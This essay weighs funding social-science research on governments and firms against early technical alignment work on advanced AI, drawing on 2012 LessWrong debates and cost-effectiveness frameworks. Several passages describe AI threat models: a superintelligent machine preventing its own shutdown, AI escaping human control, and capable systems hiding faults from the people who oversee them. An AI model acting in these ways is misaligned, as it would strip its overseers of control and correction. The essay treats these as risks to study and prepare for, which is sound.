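# Research on governments and corporations or early technical work on advanced AI: which should come first when existential risk is uncertain

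## What is being compared and why a choice arises

A researcher or a foundation may have to choose between studying how to make a government agency or company serve the public better and doing technical work on AI systems more capable than today's. Deciding which should come first is a question in cause prioritisation, the comparison of problems by how much good further work on them would do. This choice came up in a 2012 exchange on the web forum LessWrong, where some writers wanted to try reforming existing organisations before anyone tried to make powerful machines safe.

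Supporters of research on governments and corporations argue that better government or management would help people within a few years. Supporters of early technical work on advanced AI are concerned about existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, including planning and research. Each side can accept the other's facts and still disagree about which work should come first. A choice arises because money and working years are limited, and those spent on one project cannot be spent on the other.

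The rivalry between AI ethics and AI safety suggests how rarely researchers make this kind of comparison in print. AI ethics has long dealt with injustice and tangible harms from AI, while AI safety mostly tries to anticipate dangers from AI capabilities. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the two fields as competing for attention, preparedness and funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gathered 3,555 papers from both fields and used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other side. About 95.4% were classed as disengaged. Much of this is unsurprising, since a paper on a narrow technical problem has little reason to discuss another field's priorities. Still, only 59 papers were classed as facing the differences and trying to build something joint, so funders have little published work to guide them.

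### The two kinds of research

Social-science research here means economics, political science, sociology and management research on how governments and corporations behave and how people can improve them. *The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment run with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, on 600 procurement officers, the officials who buy supplies for public bodies. The experiment shifted authority from the officers' monitors to the officers and introduced performance pay. Autonomy alone reduced prices by 9% without reducing quality. Performance pay had little effect, except where the monitor did not delay approvals. Economists treat such cases as examples of the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows things you do not, to serve your interests. Some of the monitors in Punjab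 were meant to reduce this problem but contributed to it.

The company example comes from clothing factories. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) worked with 29 multinational buyers to enforce Bangladesh's legal requirement for safety committees of workers and managers in a randomly chosen half of 84 supplier factories. Within months the committees became more active and the factories scored slightly better on observed safety (0.16 standard deviations), with no detectable harm to wages, employment or productivity. At the last visit, nine to ten months after the start, those factories still scored higher on safety, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Badly managed factories did not improve. The 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building, which killed 1,134 people, led the government to require the committees, but Boudreau says the setting was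 unsuited to measuring deaths and severe injuries. So even research on existing organisations can have trouble measuring rare disasters.

The other side of the comparison is technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mentions two branches, interpretability and scalable oversight. Interpretability researchers try to work out from a model's internal calculations why it produces the answers it does. A project might search inside a current model for patterns that accompany false answers. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways people can reliably supervise complex systems, including systems whose work they cannot fully check. A project might test whether a person assisted by a second AI system catches errors that the same person would miss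 alone. Researchers have to run such experiments on existing models and hope that the methods carry over to more capable ones.

### Value at the margin

A funder who is unsure how projects will turn out can compare them by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours scores problems this way in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, so a 10% chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as certainly solving a tenth of it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that someone averse to risk may not value the two equally, but treats the rule as a good approximation. This rule matters a great deal here because much of the case for technical work on advanced AI rests on large benefits that may never come.

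The quantity to estimate is marginal value, the good done by the next unit of money or labour, rather than average value. The two can differ greatly. 80,000 Hours points out that mass immunisation of children is an extremely effective use of money, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously for that reason, so a new donor may do more good elsewhere. Neglectedness, meaning how little work a problem already receives, is a rough guide to the difference. It tends to raise the value of additional work because the people who come first take the best opportunities. 80,000 Hours estimates that annual spending is about $300 billion on global health and under $100 million on factory farming.

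Neglectedness can also mislead, because other people may be leaving a field alone for good reasons, for instance because nobody can do much in it. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives the factor too much weight. A fair comparison is between one good project and another, since a carefully chosen narrow problem usually looks better than a broad one, as "combating malaria" does next to "global health". Comparing the most promising technique in alignment research with the whole of economics would unfairly favor alignment, and comparing the Punjab experiment with everything ever written about AI would unfairly favor the experiment.

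### Three claims that people run together

Arguments for putting social science first tend to claim that research on governments and corporations is useful now, that it also helps with advanced AI, and that it should therefore come first. Someone can consistently accept that the research is useful now but deny that it should come first, because useful research only has to be better than doing nothing, while research that comes first has to be better than the best other use of the same money and people.

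GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities by cost-effectiveness, faces a version of this choice every year. It directs around $10 million annually to new randomised trials, and Brown, Salisbury and Ball (2025) stress that this has a high opportunity cost because it leaves less money for the programmes themselves. Even a trial with interesting and correct results is worth funding only if what GiveWell learns can improve its later spending by enough to make up for that cost.

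Companies build advanced AI and government agencies regulate it, so research on organisations may well bear on how people build and supervise it. This strengthens the case for such research but doesn't settle it, because someone still has to check whether a project aimed at AI directly might yield more or less per dollar.

Similarly, the possibility of catastrophe from advanced AI does not show that technical work on it should come first, because there may be nothing useful to do about even a very large problem. 80,000 Hours gives ageing as an example. It says that almost two thirds of the world's ill health results from ageing in some way and that few institutes work on prevention, but that many scientists think the problem is very hard, which counts heavily against working on it now.

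Labels encourage this bundling of separate views. *Story Imprinting* (2026), a paper on how AI assistants absorb traits from human characters they resemble, includes a scoring rubric for "neartermism". A response can earn the label by giving present people more moral weight than speculative future populations, by doubting that long-term prediction is reliable enough to guide action, or by warning that policies built around the far future threaten democratic legitimacy. The first is a moral view, the second is a view about forecasting, and the third is a political view. Many people hold one without the others, and evidence about forecasting does not change the moral question.

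### Accounting for one project

Breaking a project's value into parts makes it easier to see which part two people disagree about:

*Value = (chance that the problem arises × chance that the result is right × chance that someone uses it × benefit from its use) − what would have happened anyway*

Governments already overpay for what they buy, so research on government purchasing addresses a problem that is almost certainly real. How likely advanced AI is to act against its developers' intentions is disputed, and a sceptic who thinks it unlikely will value every technical project proportionately less. For the technical work to be useful, the problem also has to arise in roughly the form the researchers assumed. A method for one design of AI may be worth little if the builders of advanced AI choose another.

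For this purpose, a result is right if it holds where people will apply it. The Punjab finding could be correct for Punjab but wrong for a ministry with honest monitors and careless buyers. An oversight method could work on present models but fail on systems that are better at hiding mistakes. A careful study in the original setting does not rule out these failures of transfer.

Research is used only if someone with authority hears of the result, believes it and has a reason to act on it. In *How does research affect philanthropy?*, Brown estimates the value of a proposed trial from the chance that it changes GiveWell's decision, the amount of money that would move, and how much more good that money would then do. Disappointing results can also be useful. GiveWell put $250,000 towards a trial of No Lean Season, a programme meant to increase migration. The trial found much smaller effects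 than earlier trials had, and about $5 million a year that would probably have gone to the programme went elsewhere.

The benefit is how much people's lives improve once someone uses a correct result, which depends on how many people it helps, how much, and for how long. Estimating it requires a moral view. 80,000 Hours measures the scale of a problem mainly by its significance for future generations, and invites readers with other values to substitute their own measure. Anyone who gives future generations heavy weight will assign a very large benefit to preventing an existential catastrophe. People also sometimes do harm by acting on wrong results. The formula's probabilities are all chances of success, so it leaves out that harm unless the person making the estimate adds it.

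Funders already make estimates of this kind. Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) describes a grant for a trial of a statin as an added treatment for tuberculosis. Staff at the foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, multiplied a 40% chance that the trials would succeed, 60% uptake among adult patients, the number of deaths the drug might prevent, and the one year by which the grant might bring adoption forward. More than a year later, they would have put the chance of success closer to 30% and the time gained closer to three years. These revisions were large even though the drug already existed and doctors knew the disease well. Staff also didn't have to estimate whether the problem would arise, because tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year. Funders of a project on advanced AI would have to estimate that too, with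 no comparable record to base it on.

The easiest part of the comparison to forget is what would have happened anyway. In a December 2014 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt observed that if one team leaves a solvable problem alone, someone else usually solves it later, so the team's contribution is the time saved. He compared spending an extra dollar on research today with keeping it for a year and spending it then. Waiting earns interest, while spending now adds a small chance of a solution this year. He wrote that chance as *k*/*z*, where *k* is the problem's tractability and *z* is everything anyone has spent on it so far. If *B* is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, spending the dollar now is worth *kB*/*z*, which can be compared with the interest from waiting. In this formula, *B* corresponds to scale, *k* to tractability, and division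 by *z* to neglectedness.

That model suits a discovery that yields steady benefits, where a year's delay loses a year's benefit. It fits poorly when the discovery is needed by a deadline. Cotton-Barratt himself set aside the case of a code-breaker who wants to read a single message. A method for controlling advanced AI that arrived a year after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent it. On the other hand, AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products do as customers ask, so some technical work will get done without outside funding, and an outside funder should not claim credit for that part.

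### What "near-term" can mean

People often describe the choice as one between near-term and long-term research. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers on AI and society mixed four different scales when using those words: capabilities (whether the work concerns current AI or much more advanced systems), impacts (whether the effects on society come soon or far in the future), certainty (how well anyone understands the issue) and extremity (how large the effects might be). Each of these is a matter of degree. One definition the paper quotes used the date of the issues for "near-term" and the state of the technology for "long-term", so the two terms belonged to different scales.

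This confusion has sidetracked real debates. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in reply that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the risk at the time, which a survey about dates could not settle.

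None of the four scales measures when the research itself takes place, which also matters when deciding what to fund next. The procurement experiment and the interpretability project could both begin this month. They differ in when the benefit comes and in how sure anyone can be that what they study will exist. These two differences do not always go together, and neither depends strictly on discipline. Political scientists who study how constitutions fail have well-documented cases, but may wait decades before a country adopts their advice. Interpretability researchers who find the cause of a fault in a current model may see a company fix it within months, whatever their work later contributes to controlling advanced AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone were especially concerned about the combinations that a two-way split hides, such as the lasting inequality that present-day algorithms might produce.

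They also suggest that a central cause of the divide may be the tension between working on well-understood problems and working on problems that could be extreme. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng was questioning whether anyone could work productively on the problem yet, not how bad it would be. In the accounting above, that is a doubt about getting a right and usable result.

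The term "near-term benefit" is most useful if it means only a gain to people alive now that someone can observe within about ten years of the research. The Punjab savings meet this definition, as would a fix to a current AI model that came from interpretability work. A project with no near-term benefit may still need to start today if the work takes a long time and the date of the danger is unknown.

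## The case for studying governments and corporations first

One reason to fund social-science research first is that it helps people sooner. Some supporters also argued on LessWrong in 2012 that governments and corporations already present the problem people fear from advanced AI, in a form researchers can work on now. If they were right, a funder could get near-term benefits while still preparing for AI.

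### Organisations as the intelligences already here

Sebastian Benthall's *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* (2012) responds to writers on AI risk such as Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) had written that people may create human-level AI this century, and that an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems, may follow shortly afterwards. Benthall summarised the worry in four steps: machines are getting smarter; a smart enough machine will try to make itself smarter still, and will want resources to do so; if its goals are not friendly to people, the result could be a disaster; and friendly goals are unlikely unless someone takes precautions.

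Benthall accepted the logic but thought it already applied to organisations, by which he meant groups of people who coordinate, together with their computers. Economists routinely model organisations as having preferences, and organisations are good at bringing about what they prefer. Muehlhauser had told him in conversation that organisations should not count, because none is better than people at everything. Some are better than most people at drilling oil wells, but they don't usually write the best novels. Benthall replied that only the skills relevant to an organisation's goals matter, and an oil company doesn't need to write novels. It can, however, add to its ability to think by buying computers, hiring analysts and paying for AI research. He concluded that some organisations may be cleverer than any person and have motives very unlike a person's, which he called being "mean".

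The resemblance is only partial (AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* accepts the label for corporations "only in a limited sense"). Even if it were complete, dangerous organisations would be a second thing to worry about and, as one commenter pointed out, would not make a dangerous AI any less likely. In the discussion under his post, Benthall gave two more reasons to worry less about AI. A new artificial superintelligence would have to compete with existing organisations. Computer scientists have also proved limits on how efficiently any program can solve many kinds of problem, so a machine that only rewrote its own code would probably stop getting much better. Muehlhauser referred him to an earlier debate between Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, about whether AI would "go foom", slang for sudden runaway self-improvement. Benthall found Hanson's doubts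 largely convincing.

Much of the thread was about whether organisations improve themselves in the same runaway way. Benthall's example was a software company whose developers improve the program they use to track their own bugs. The commenter falenas108 answered that what matters is how much further improvement each improvement produces. If the average is 0.9, the gains shrink to about a third of their original size after ten rounds, whereas at 1.1 they grow to about 2.6 times that size. falenas108 put companies well below one and a self-improving AI above it, but neither side had measurements.

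### Shpitser's easier problem

Benthall's post did not recommend any research, but the computer scientist Ilya Shpitser did in a comment under it. He wrote that political science, social science and economics already study very capable entities whose interests may differ from ours, so research on making AI friendly should connect with some subproblem in those fields. He argued that the subproblem ought to be easier than the full problem and that its solution "will immediately pay off". He had once suggested this to Michael Vassar, another participant in these debates, who did not think it would be easier, for reasons Shpitser never understood.

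When Muehlhauser asked what he had in mind, Shpitser proposed taking something that already exists and doesn't suddenly improve itself, and making it friendly. His examples were North Korea, Microsoft, the United Nations and a non-profit organisation. He gave three reasons for expecting this to be easier than the AI problem:

- There is much more time, because no existing organisation is about to "foom".
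- Researchers can test their theories on real cases.
- Organisations are cleverer than individual people, but not so clever that nobody can understand their goals and methods.

The Punjab procurement experiment has all of these features. Everyone involved could understand what an officer or a monitor might want. If prices had gone up instead, the government would have lost some money but could have reversed the change. Nobody can count on a second attempt once an AI system has escaped control.

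The point about time is also a reason not to put this research first. An organisation that will be much the same in ten years is easier to study, but studying it can also wait ten years. Waiting would harm people, who would go on living under bad government in the meantime, but that is the ordinary reason for doing social science and doesn't depend on AI. To conclude that this research should come first because it is easier, Shpitser also has to claim that people must learn from organisations before they can make progress on AI.

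He claimed that if we can't make existing organisations friendly, even with all these advantages, we have no hope of doing it with a self-improving AI.

### The replies in the thread

Muehlhauser answered that he did not know what it would mean to make a corporation friendly. He thought that working out what friendliness requires would probably take a superintelligence. He had in mind coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal in which an AI begins by working out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. When Shpitser pressed him, he conceded that people could make progress on the theory without a superintelligence, but said they couldn't test it by making a corporation friendly.

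The two men were using different standards. Muehlhauser wanted something one could safely trust with nearly unlimited power, a standard no reform of Microsoft would meet. Shpitser seems to have meant something more like ordinary improvement. Shpitser attributed their disagreement to his own uncertainty about what kind of AI would succeed. Muehlhauser was thinking of a single carefully planned mind, whereas Shpitser also took seriously "bazaar minds", made up of many agents that compete and interact. He saw value, for such minds, in learning how to arrange agents who may be stupid, corrupt or evil so that the whole is none of those things. Economists call this mechanism design, the study of rules under which self-interested participants produce good results.

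Shpitser's conditional gives a funder no reason to do the social science first under either standard. Nobody has ever made an organisation friendly by Muehlhauser's standard, so the conditional would mean that the AI problem is hopeless and not worth working on. People have sometimes met the lower standard, as in Punjab, and in that case the conditional implies nothing about whether AI is hopeless.

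Other commenters doubted that organisations were the easier case. One, khafra, argued that AI has the larger advantages because software is made of parts that do exactly what people tell them to, with fewer layers between those parts and the system's goals. Another, cypher197, thought that building an efficient and friendly organisation out of people might well be harder than building a friendly AI, because people lie, embezzle, forget their instructions and make excuses, while a computer's processor can rely on its memory.

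This reply was stronger in 2012 than it is now. Developers of current AI systems train a model on a huge number of examples instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and the behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted. The computer carries out each multiplication exactly as instructed, but none of those instructions sets the model's goals, and interpretability research exists because people can't work out the goals from the arithmetic. Tim Tyler, who argued with cypher197 in the same thread, also objected that organisations will build the machines and will tend to give them their own values, so obedient parts are not reassuring if the organisation has bad aims.

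Another objection concerned where extra effort does the most good. A commenter called Gavin agreed that harmful organisations had killed tens of millions of people, but pointed out that many people and institutions already fight them. Gavin argued that the AI threat, if real, would be sudden and irreversible, and that even the people trying to build advanced AI were ignoring it. Another LessWrong discussion, *The UFAI among us* (short for "unfriendly AI"), contains a sharper version of this objection. A reply there, which a later commenter credits to "Eliezer", presumably Yudkowsky, complains that calling corporations superintelligent diverts effort from a neglected risk to "the same old rope that millions of other people are pulling on".

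This objection is an argument from neglectedness, which is usually weak when applied to a whole field. Millions of people campaign about corporations, but far fewer run controlled trials of who should approve a government's purchases, and Shpitser was asking for a subproblem of about that size. Gavin's description of AI developers is also out of date, since companies that build advanced AI now do some safety research of their own. The objection still has some force against anyone who treats general anti-corporate politics as preparation for AI.

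### Does failure with organisations mean failure with AI?

Even if people had failed, by whatever standard, to make organisations serve them, this would show that AI is hopeless only if AI is at least as hard in every way that matters. Shpitser named some ways in which AI is harder, but a problem that is harder in several ways can be easier in another, and that one may determine whether it can be solved. Employers have never managed to stop clerks from making arithmetic mistakes, despite centuries of practice, plenty of real cases and clerks whose motives anyone can understand, yet pocket calculators hardly ever make them. Shpitser's reasoning, applied to clerks and calculators, would have led to the false conclusion that building reliable calculators was hopeless.

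AI is in some ways easier to study than a government. Developers can run the same model thousands of times, changing one thing each time, and then restore the original. Nobody can do this to a ministry, because its staff remember the last reform and some of them have learnt how to get round it. However, AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* observes that physical measures such as fences can control where people go but are less likely to be reliable at controlling the spread of software. Each problem is harder than the other in some respects, so it is difficult to say that one contains the other.

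Organisations can go unreformed because nobody knows how to improve them, or because the people who know lack the power to do it. North Korea is a poor test of theories of good government because its rulers would not let a political scientist try one, so the failure there is mostly a lack of power. The same is true, less dramatically, of a company whose shareholders like it the way it is. An AI developer who knew how to make a model reliable would at least have the authority to change it, though perhaps not the commercial incentive. The record of unreformed organisations therefore tells us much about AI only in the cases where nobody knew what to do.

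A weaker version of Shpitser's conditional still holds. If a method of supervision keeps failing among people, even with plenty of time and many attempts, then anyone who wants to use it on AI should explain why it would work better there. Suppose an AI company plans to have one AI system approve the work of another. The Punjab monitors delayed approvals and helped to keep prices high, so it is reasonable to ask what the approving system would gain from doing its job badly. This is a good reason to fund some research on organisations alongside technical work, but only a weak reason to finish that research before starting the technical work.

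AI Impacts also suggests that evidence from human organisations would be especially useful if people have solved problems of control in some cases. Shpitser instead emphasised learning from whether we fail, but we would probably learn more from a success, because it would give us a method we could try on AI.

### Working where results can be seen

Another argument for putting social science first is that people correct their mistakes when they can see the results of what they do. This argument doesn't depend on organisations resembling AI. A ministry that changes its purchasing rules can check prices the following year, but someone who believes that a certain kind of AI will be dangerous in thirty years may spend a career on that belief before finding out whether it is true.

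One LessWrong commenter made an extreme version of this argument. The commenter claimed that beliefs about distant and abstract matters have no connection to reality and, outside a few technical fields such as physics, are generally less accurate than random chance. In the commenter's view, these beliefs usually do people no harm because people don't act on them, but intellectuals are in more danger because they value consistency and may start acting on them. The commenter's examples of the results ranged from money wasted on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence to the attacks of September 11. The commenter advised working only where there is some feedback on the benefits, and preferring a small good to a large harm.

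Another commenter called the claim that distant beliefs are reliably worse than chance an overstatement, and pointed out that the conclusion seems to rely on it, which it does. On a yes-or-no question, beliefs that were reliably worse than chance would be very useful, because one could believe the opposite. The first commenter can reasonably claim only that distant beliefs are often little better than guesses. But this applies equally to the belief that advanced AI will turn out to be harmless, or that there will be time to deal with it later. A funder who ignores the subject is acting on one of those beliefs, and is no more likely to be corrected in time than one who funds early technical work.

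The strongest reply to the feedback argument is that feedback can't cover every danger. People learn from disasters that happen, leave survivors and could happen again. If a catastrophe ended in extinction, the first clear result would come too late for anyone to use. A rule of working only on problems with feedback would therefore exclude the worst dangers, however likely they were. Nobody would choose that rule for a nuclear power station, where engineers work on accidents that have never happened by using evidence from tests of parts, near misses and smaller failures.

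Technical researchers on AI can use similar substitutes. They can test in weeks whether a second AI system helps people catch errors, but they can't observe whether the method will still work on a much more capable system. Social scientists have the same difficulty when they go beyond what they measured, as Boudreau would in using results on safety committees to draw conclusions about deaths. It can also take several rounds of feedback to correct a mistake, as it did with No Lean Season.

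So a preference for feedback is more useful for choosing between projects than between disciplines. It counts heavily against theoretical work on an AI design that nobody has built and perhaps nobody will, but much less against experiments on existing models. It also counts against some social science, such as advice on a constitution that a country may adopt in forty years. Economists still do better by this standard on average, because they can often observe the final benefit, such as money saved or people treated, and so rely less on proxies.

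### If AI turns out to be normal technology

More recent support comes from two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that AI will arrive as a sudden shock. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, and they think that keeping control will not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

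Their argument depends on separating AI methods from the products people build with them and from how people use those products. Methods can improve very quickly while use changes slowly. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it clearly raised productivity, because owners had to redesign their factories' layout, reorganise the work, and change how they hired and trained people. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures cover a single month early in the technology's spread, so they don't show how fast use grew afterwards.

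Safety concerns further slow the adoption of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting, for example, whether they will commit a crime. Most of these rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. One reason for caution is that complex models fail in ways that testers miss. Epic, a health software company, made a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

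They therefore recommend that governments make it a priority to reduce uncertainty about AI and rely mainly on resilience against catastrophic risks, which roughly means being able to limit damage and recover from it without having predicted its exact form. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. These help whether the cause is a bad program, a panicking trader or a much more capable AI. They also think that drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

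Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI supports research on organisations, though they do not argue that economics should be funded before alignment research. If organisations set the pace at which AI spreads and provide most of the control over it, then knowing how hospitals and companies adopt new tools, and how they notice when a tool is failing, is close to the centre of AI safety. They also note that knowledge about society often requires experiments on people and organisations, and that the burden such experiments place on society limits how fast anyone can run them, with or without AI. One could add that this is a reason to start early, because a trial that follows a ministry through a budget year will still take a year, even though a future AI system might greatly speed up mathematics or programming.

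The strength of this argument depends on whether they are right about speed. They "reject 'fast takeoff' scenarios", and for that reason do not try to imagine a world beyond the one they describe. They also think the risks come mainly from deploying AI, so rapid progress in methods matters less. They would be wrong about that if an AI system could do serious damage while its developers were still testing it, because slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not then give organisations time to adapt.

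The essay is also hard to use for setting priorities because Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and do not attach probabilities to the others, while the case for technical work on advanced AI rests on outcomes far from the median. Work that holds up in many futures may not do the most good on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that research on resilience is worth 10 units if AI develops slowly and 2 if it develops suddenly, while technical work is worth 1 and 100. The research on resilience does some good either way, but the technical work has the higher expected value once the chance of sudden development is above about 8%. A funder who puts that chance at one in ten could accept most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about hospitals and factories and still pay for the technical work first.

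## The case for starting technical work on advanced AI early

That last example simply assumed that technical work would be worth 100 units if AI developed suddenly. Anyone who wants to fund the work first has to explain why research done years before a danger appears would be worth anything like that much. Most explanations come down to an argument like this one:

1. Advanced AI could become dangerous suddenly.
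2. The harm could be irreversible, so people could not learn to prevent it by trial and error.
3. Few people are working on the problem.
4. Researchers have to do some of the work in sequence, and extra people cannot hurry it later.
5. Early work is therefore worth more than its uncertain prospects suggest.

The premises are empirical claims, although nobody can test all of them yet. The conclusion also requires the value judgement that a small chance of preventing a catastrophe can be worth more than a modest but nearly certain benefit.

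### A danger without a second attempt

The worry about suddenness mainly concerns the intelligence explosion that Muehlhauser and Salamon thought might follow human-level AI. Stuart Russell also worries that there may be little warning, despite his much longer forecast. Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review of his 2019 book, quotes him as putting superintelligent AI about eighty years away, which he considers more conservative than the typical AI researcher's view. But he also wrote that it could arrive "quite suddenly" if only one conceptual breakthrough is missing.

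The claim about suddenness would be wrong if AI systems took over most AI research and progress did not speed up, perhaps because each improvement made the next one harder to find. Steady progress while people still do most of the research is weaker evidence against the claim, because the claim is about what happens after AI systems take over.

People usually limit the harm from a mistake by noticing it and changing course, but they can't do this if the mistake is irreversible. If people die out, or permanently lose control to AI systems, the loss includes everything that would have come later. The developers of a sufficiently dangerous AI would have to get it right before anyone had seen such a failure.

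In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell argues that people could not count on switching off a superintelligent machine, because it would already have anticipated this and taken steps to prevent it. It would do so even without a wish to live, since it would fail at whatever objective it has if it were switched off. This argument assumes that the system pursues its objective single-mindedly, which future systems may not all do.

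A less demanding reason is that trial and error only works if somebody notices the error. In his 2023 essay *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner writes that companies make their models behave well largely by training them on people's ratings of their answers. He imagines a business using a much more capable model, which proposes a long series of actions and computer code. If raters can't follow the plan, they can't tell whether it breaks the law and may well approve it. Aschenbrenner notes that one needn't believe in extinction risk to take this seriously. The business could recover from a fine, but people would be just as unable to check a plan for designing the next, still more capable AI system.

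Physicists have at least once had to assess a danger without trial and error. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* recounts how scientists at Los Alamos had to work out, before the first atomic test, whether the explosion could start a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen. They did the calculation and decided that the margin of safety was satisfactory. They trusted the answer because the laws governing nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. AI researchers have no comparable laws for predicting what a new system will do. This makes early work harder, but it also gives that work a purpose, which is to make such a calculation possible or find a test that could replace it.

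The argument from irreversibility would fail if the faults of very capable systems always appeared first, in much the same form, in weaker systems that people could still correct. Developers could then learn by trial and error on the weaker systems. A record of many small failures and repairs is some evidence that faults appear early in this way, but it is weaker evidence than it seems if more capable systems are also better at hiding their faults.

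### Who else is working on it

In the thread under *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, Gavin relied on the claim that few people work on the problem. He argued that harmful organisations had killed millions but already had plenty of opponents, while even the people building AI ignored its dangers. He thought these opponents had been winning for a few hundred years, and that 2012 was by many measures the best year the world had ever had.

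Eleven years later, Aschenbrenner gave rough figures for how neglected technical safety work was. He accepted an estimate of 300 full-time technical researchers on AI safety, which he considered generous. Extrapolating from the 30,000 people who attended one conference, he guessed that at least 100,000 people worked on machine learning. OpenAI had about 400 employees, with around seven on the team trying to supervise systems more capable than people. These figures are now three years old, but even if the ratio of about 300 to one were wrong by a factor of ten, technical safety research would still be a small field.

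A new headcount could show that the claim that few people work on the problem is wrong. Even if the claim is true, it may not matter much if plenty of people will join once the danger becomes obvious. Aschenbrenner expects something like this. He compares warning about AI in 2023 to warning about covid in February 2020, a few weeks before America went from dismissing the disease to locking down. If thousands of able researchers will arrive in time, someone who starts today adds only what they could not do. The case for early work then depends heavily on whether some research takes years no matter how many people do it.

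### Ord's reasons for waiting and for starting

Some work has to be done in stages, each of which depends on the one before. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this property serial depth in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014). Builders have to finish the structure of one storey of a skyscraper before they can start the next, and deep research may have similar stages. If a safety method needed four stages of five years each, researchers would have to begin twenty years before anyone needed it, and adding many more researchers in year nineteen would not help much.

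Ord was less certain about this claim than about any other consideration in his essay. The business examples he knew of suggested delays of a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how far ahead safety research had to begin. The claim would be doubtful if large, late efforts in comparable fields usually caught up. The makers of the covid vaccines drew on decades of earlier research into vaccines and genetic material, so the vaccines' arrival within a year isn't clear evidence that late efforts can catch up.

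Ord's main reason for working later is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or what would help. He imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may discover that AI was not the most important risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Later tools might also have made her work much easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

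But some kinds of work are worth more the earlier they happen:

- Setting a course: if a movement is training the wrong kind of specialist, finding this out sooner wastes fewer careers.
- Improving oneself or one's organisation: a skill learnt at 25 is useful for longer than one learnt at 55.
- Growth: money in a bank or the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, while people persuaded to join a field can persuade others.

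Ord guessed that an hour of early movement building could very well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. He added that a movement can grow too fast, which may change its values or make it more likely to collapse, and that growth levels off once the most interested people have joined. Building up money, influence and trained people also depends less on foreseeing what the problem will look like, because these resources can be redirected when it becomes clearer.

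Ord's advice only partly supports early technical work. He recommended more effort on direction, skills and growth over the following decade, and more direct research on specific risks in the decades after that. He allowed exceptions where early research would show whether a risk was credible, give the subject academic standing, or help to attract money and people. Research in these cases is valuable mainly for its effect on later work, so a funder who followed his advice in 2014 would have paid for some technical research but judged it largely by whether it led to more researchers or better-informed ones.

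### A year of training or a year of research

Suppose an experienced researcher can spend the next year either doing research or training newcomers. Let *d* be the value of her research that year, relative to a year of her research just before advanced AI arrives. If she trains *n* people who would not otherwise have joined the field, and each does *t* years of research at a fraction *q* of her productivity, the training is worth *n* × *q* × *t*. The numbers below are invented, except for Ord's tenth.

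If advanced AI is twenty years away, a researcher's work this year might be worth 0.1 years of late research. Suppose she instead trains two people, who need another year and a half of study and then each do ten years of research at half her productivity. Training them is worth 2 × 0.5 × 10, or 10 years of late research, a hundred times as much as her own research. Even if the newcomers also worked too early and their research lost nine tenths of its value, training them would still be worth ten times as much.

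If advanced AI is three years away, she can see the problem fairly well, and her year of research might be worth 0.8. The same two newcomers would finish studying six months before it arrives. Training them is then worth 2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5, so she should do the research.

The second result is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. With three and a half years to go, each newcomer would have a full year to work, and training would again be the better choice, at 1.0 against 0.8. But if one of the two newcomers would have joined the field anyway, training would need just over four years to be the better choice. So it matters a lot whether newcomers join because of her, which is probably easier to find out than when advanced AI will arrive.

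### Overpopulation on Mars

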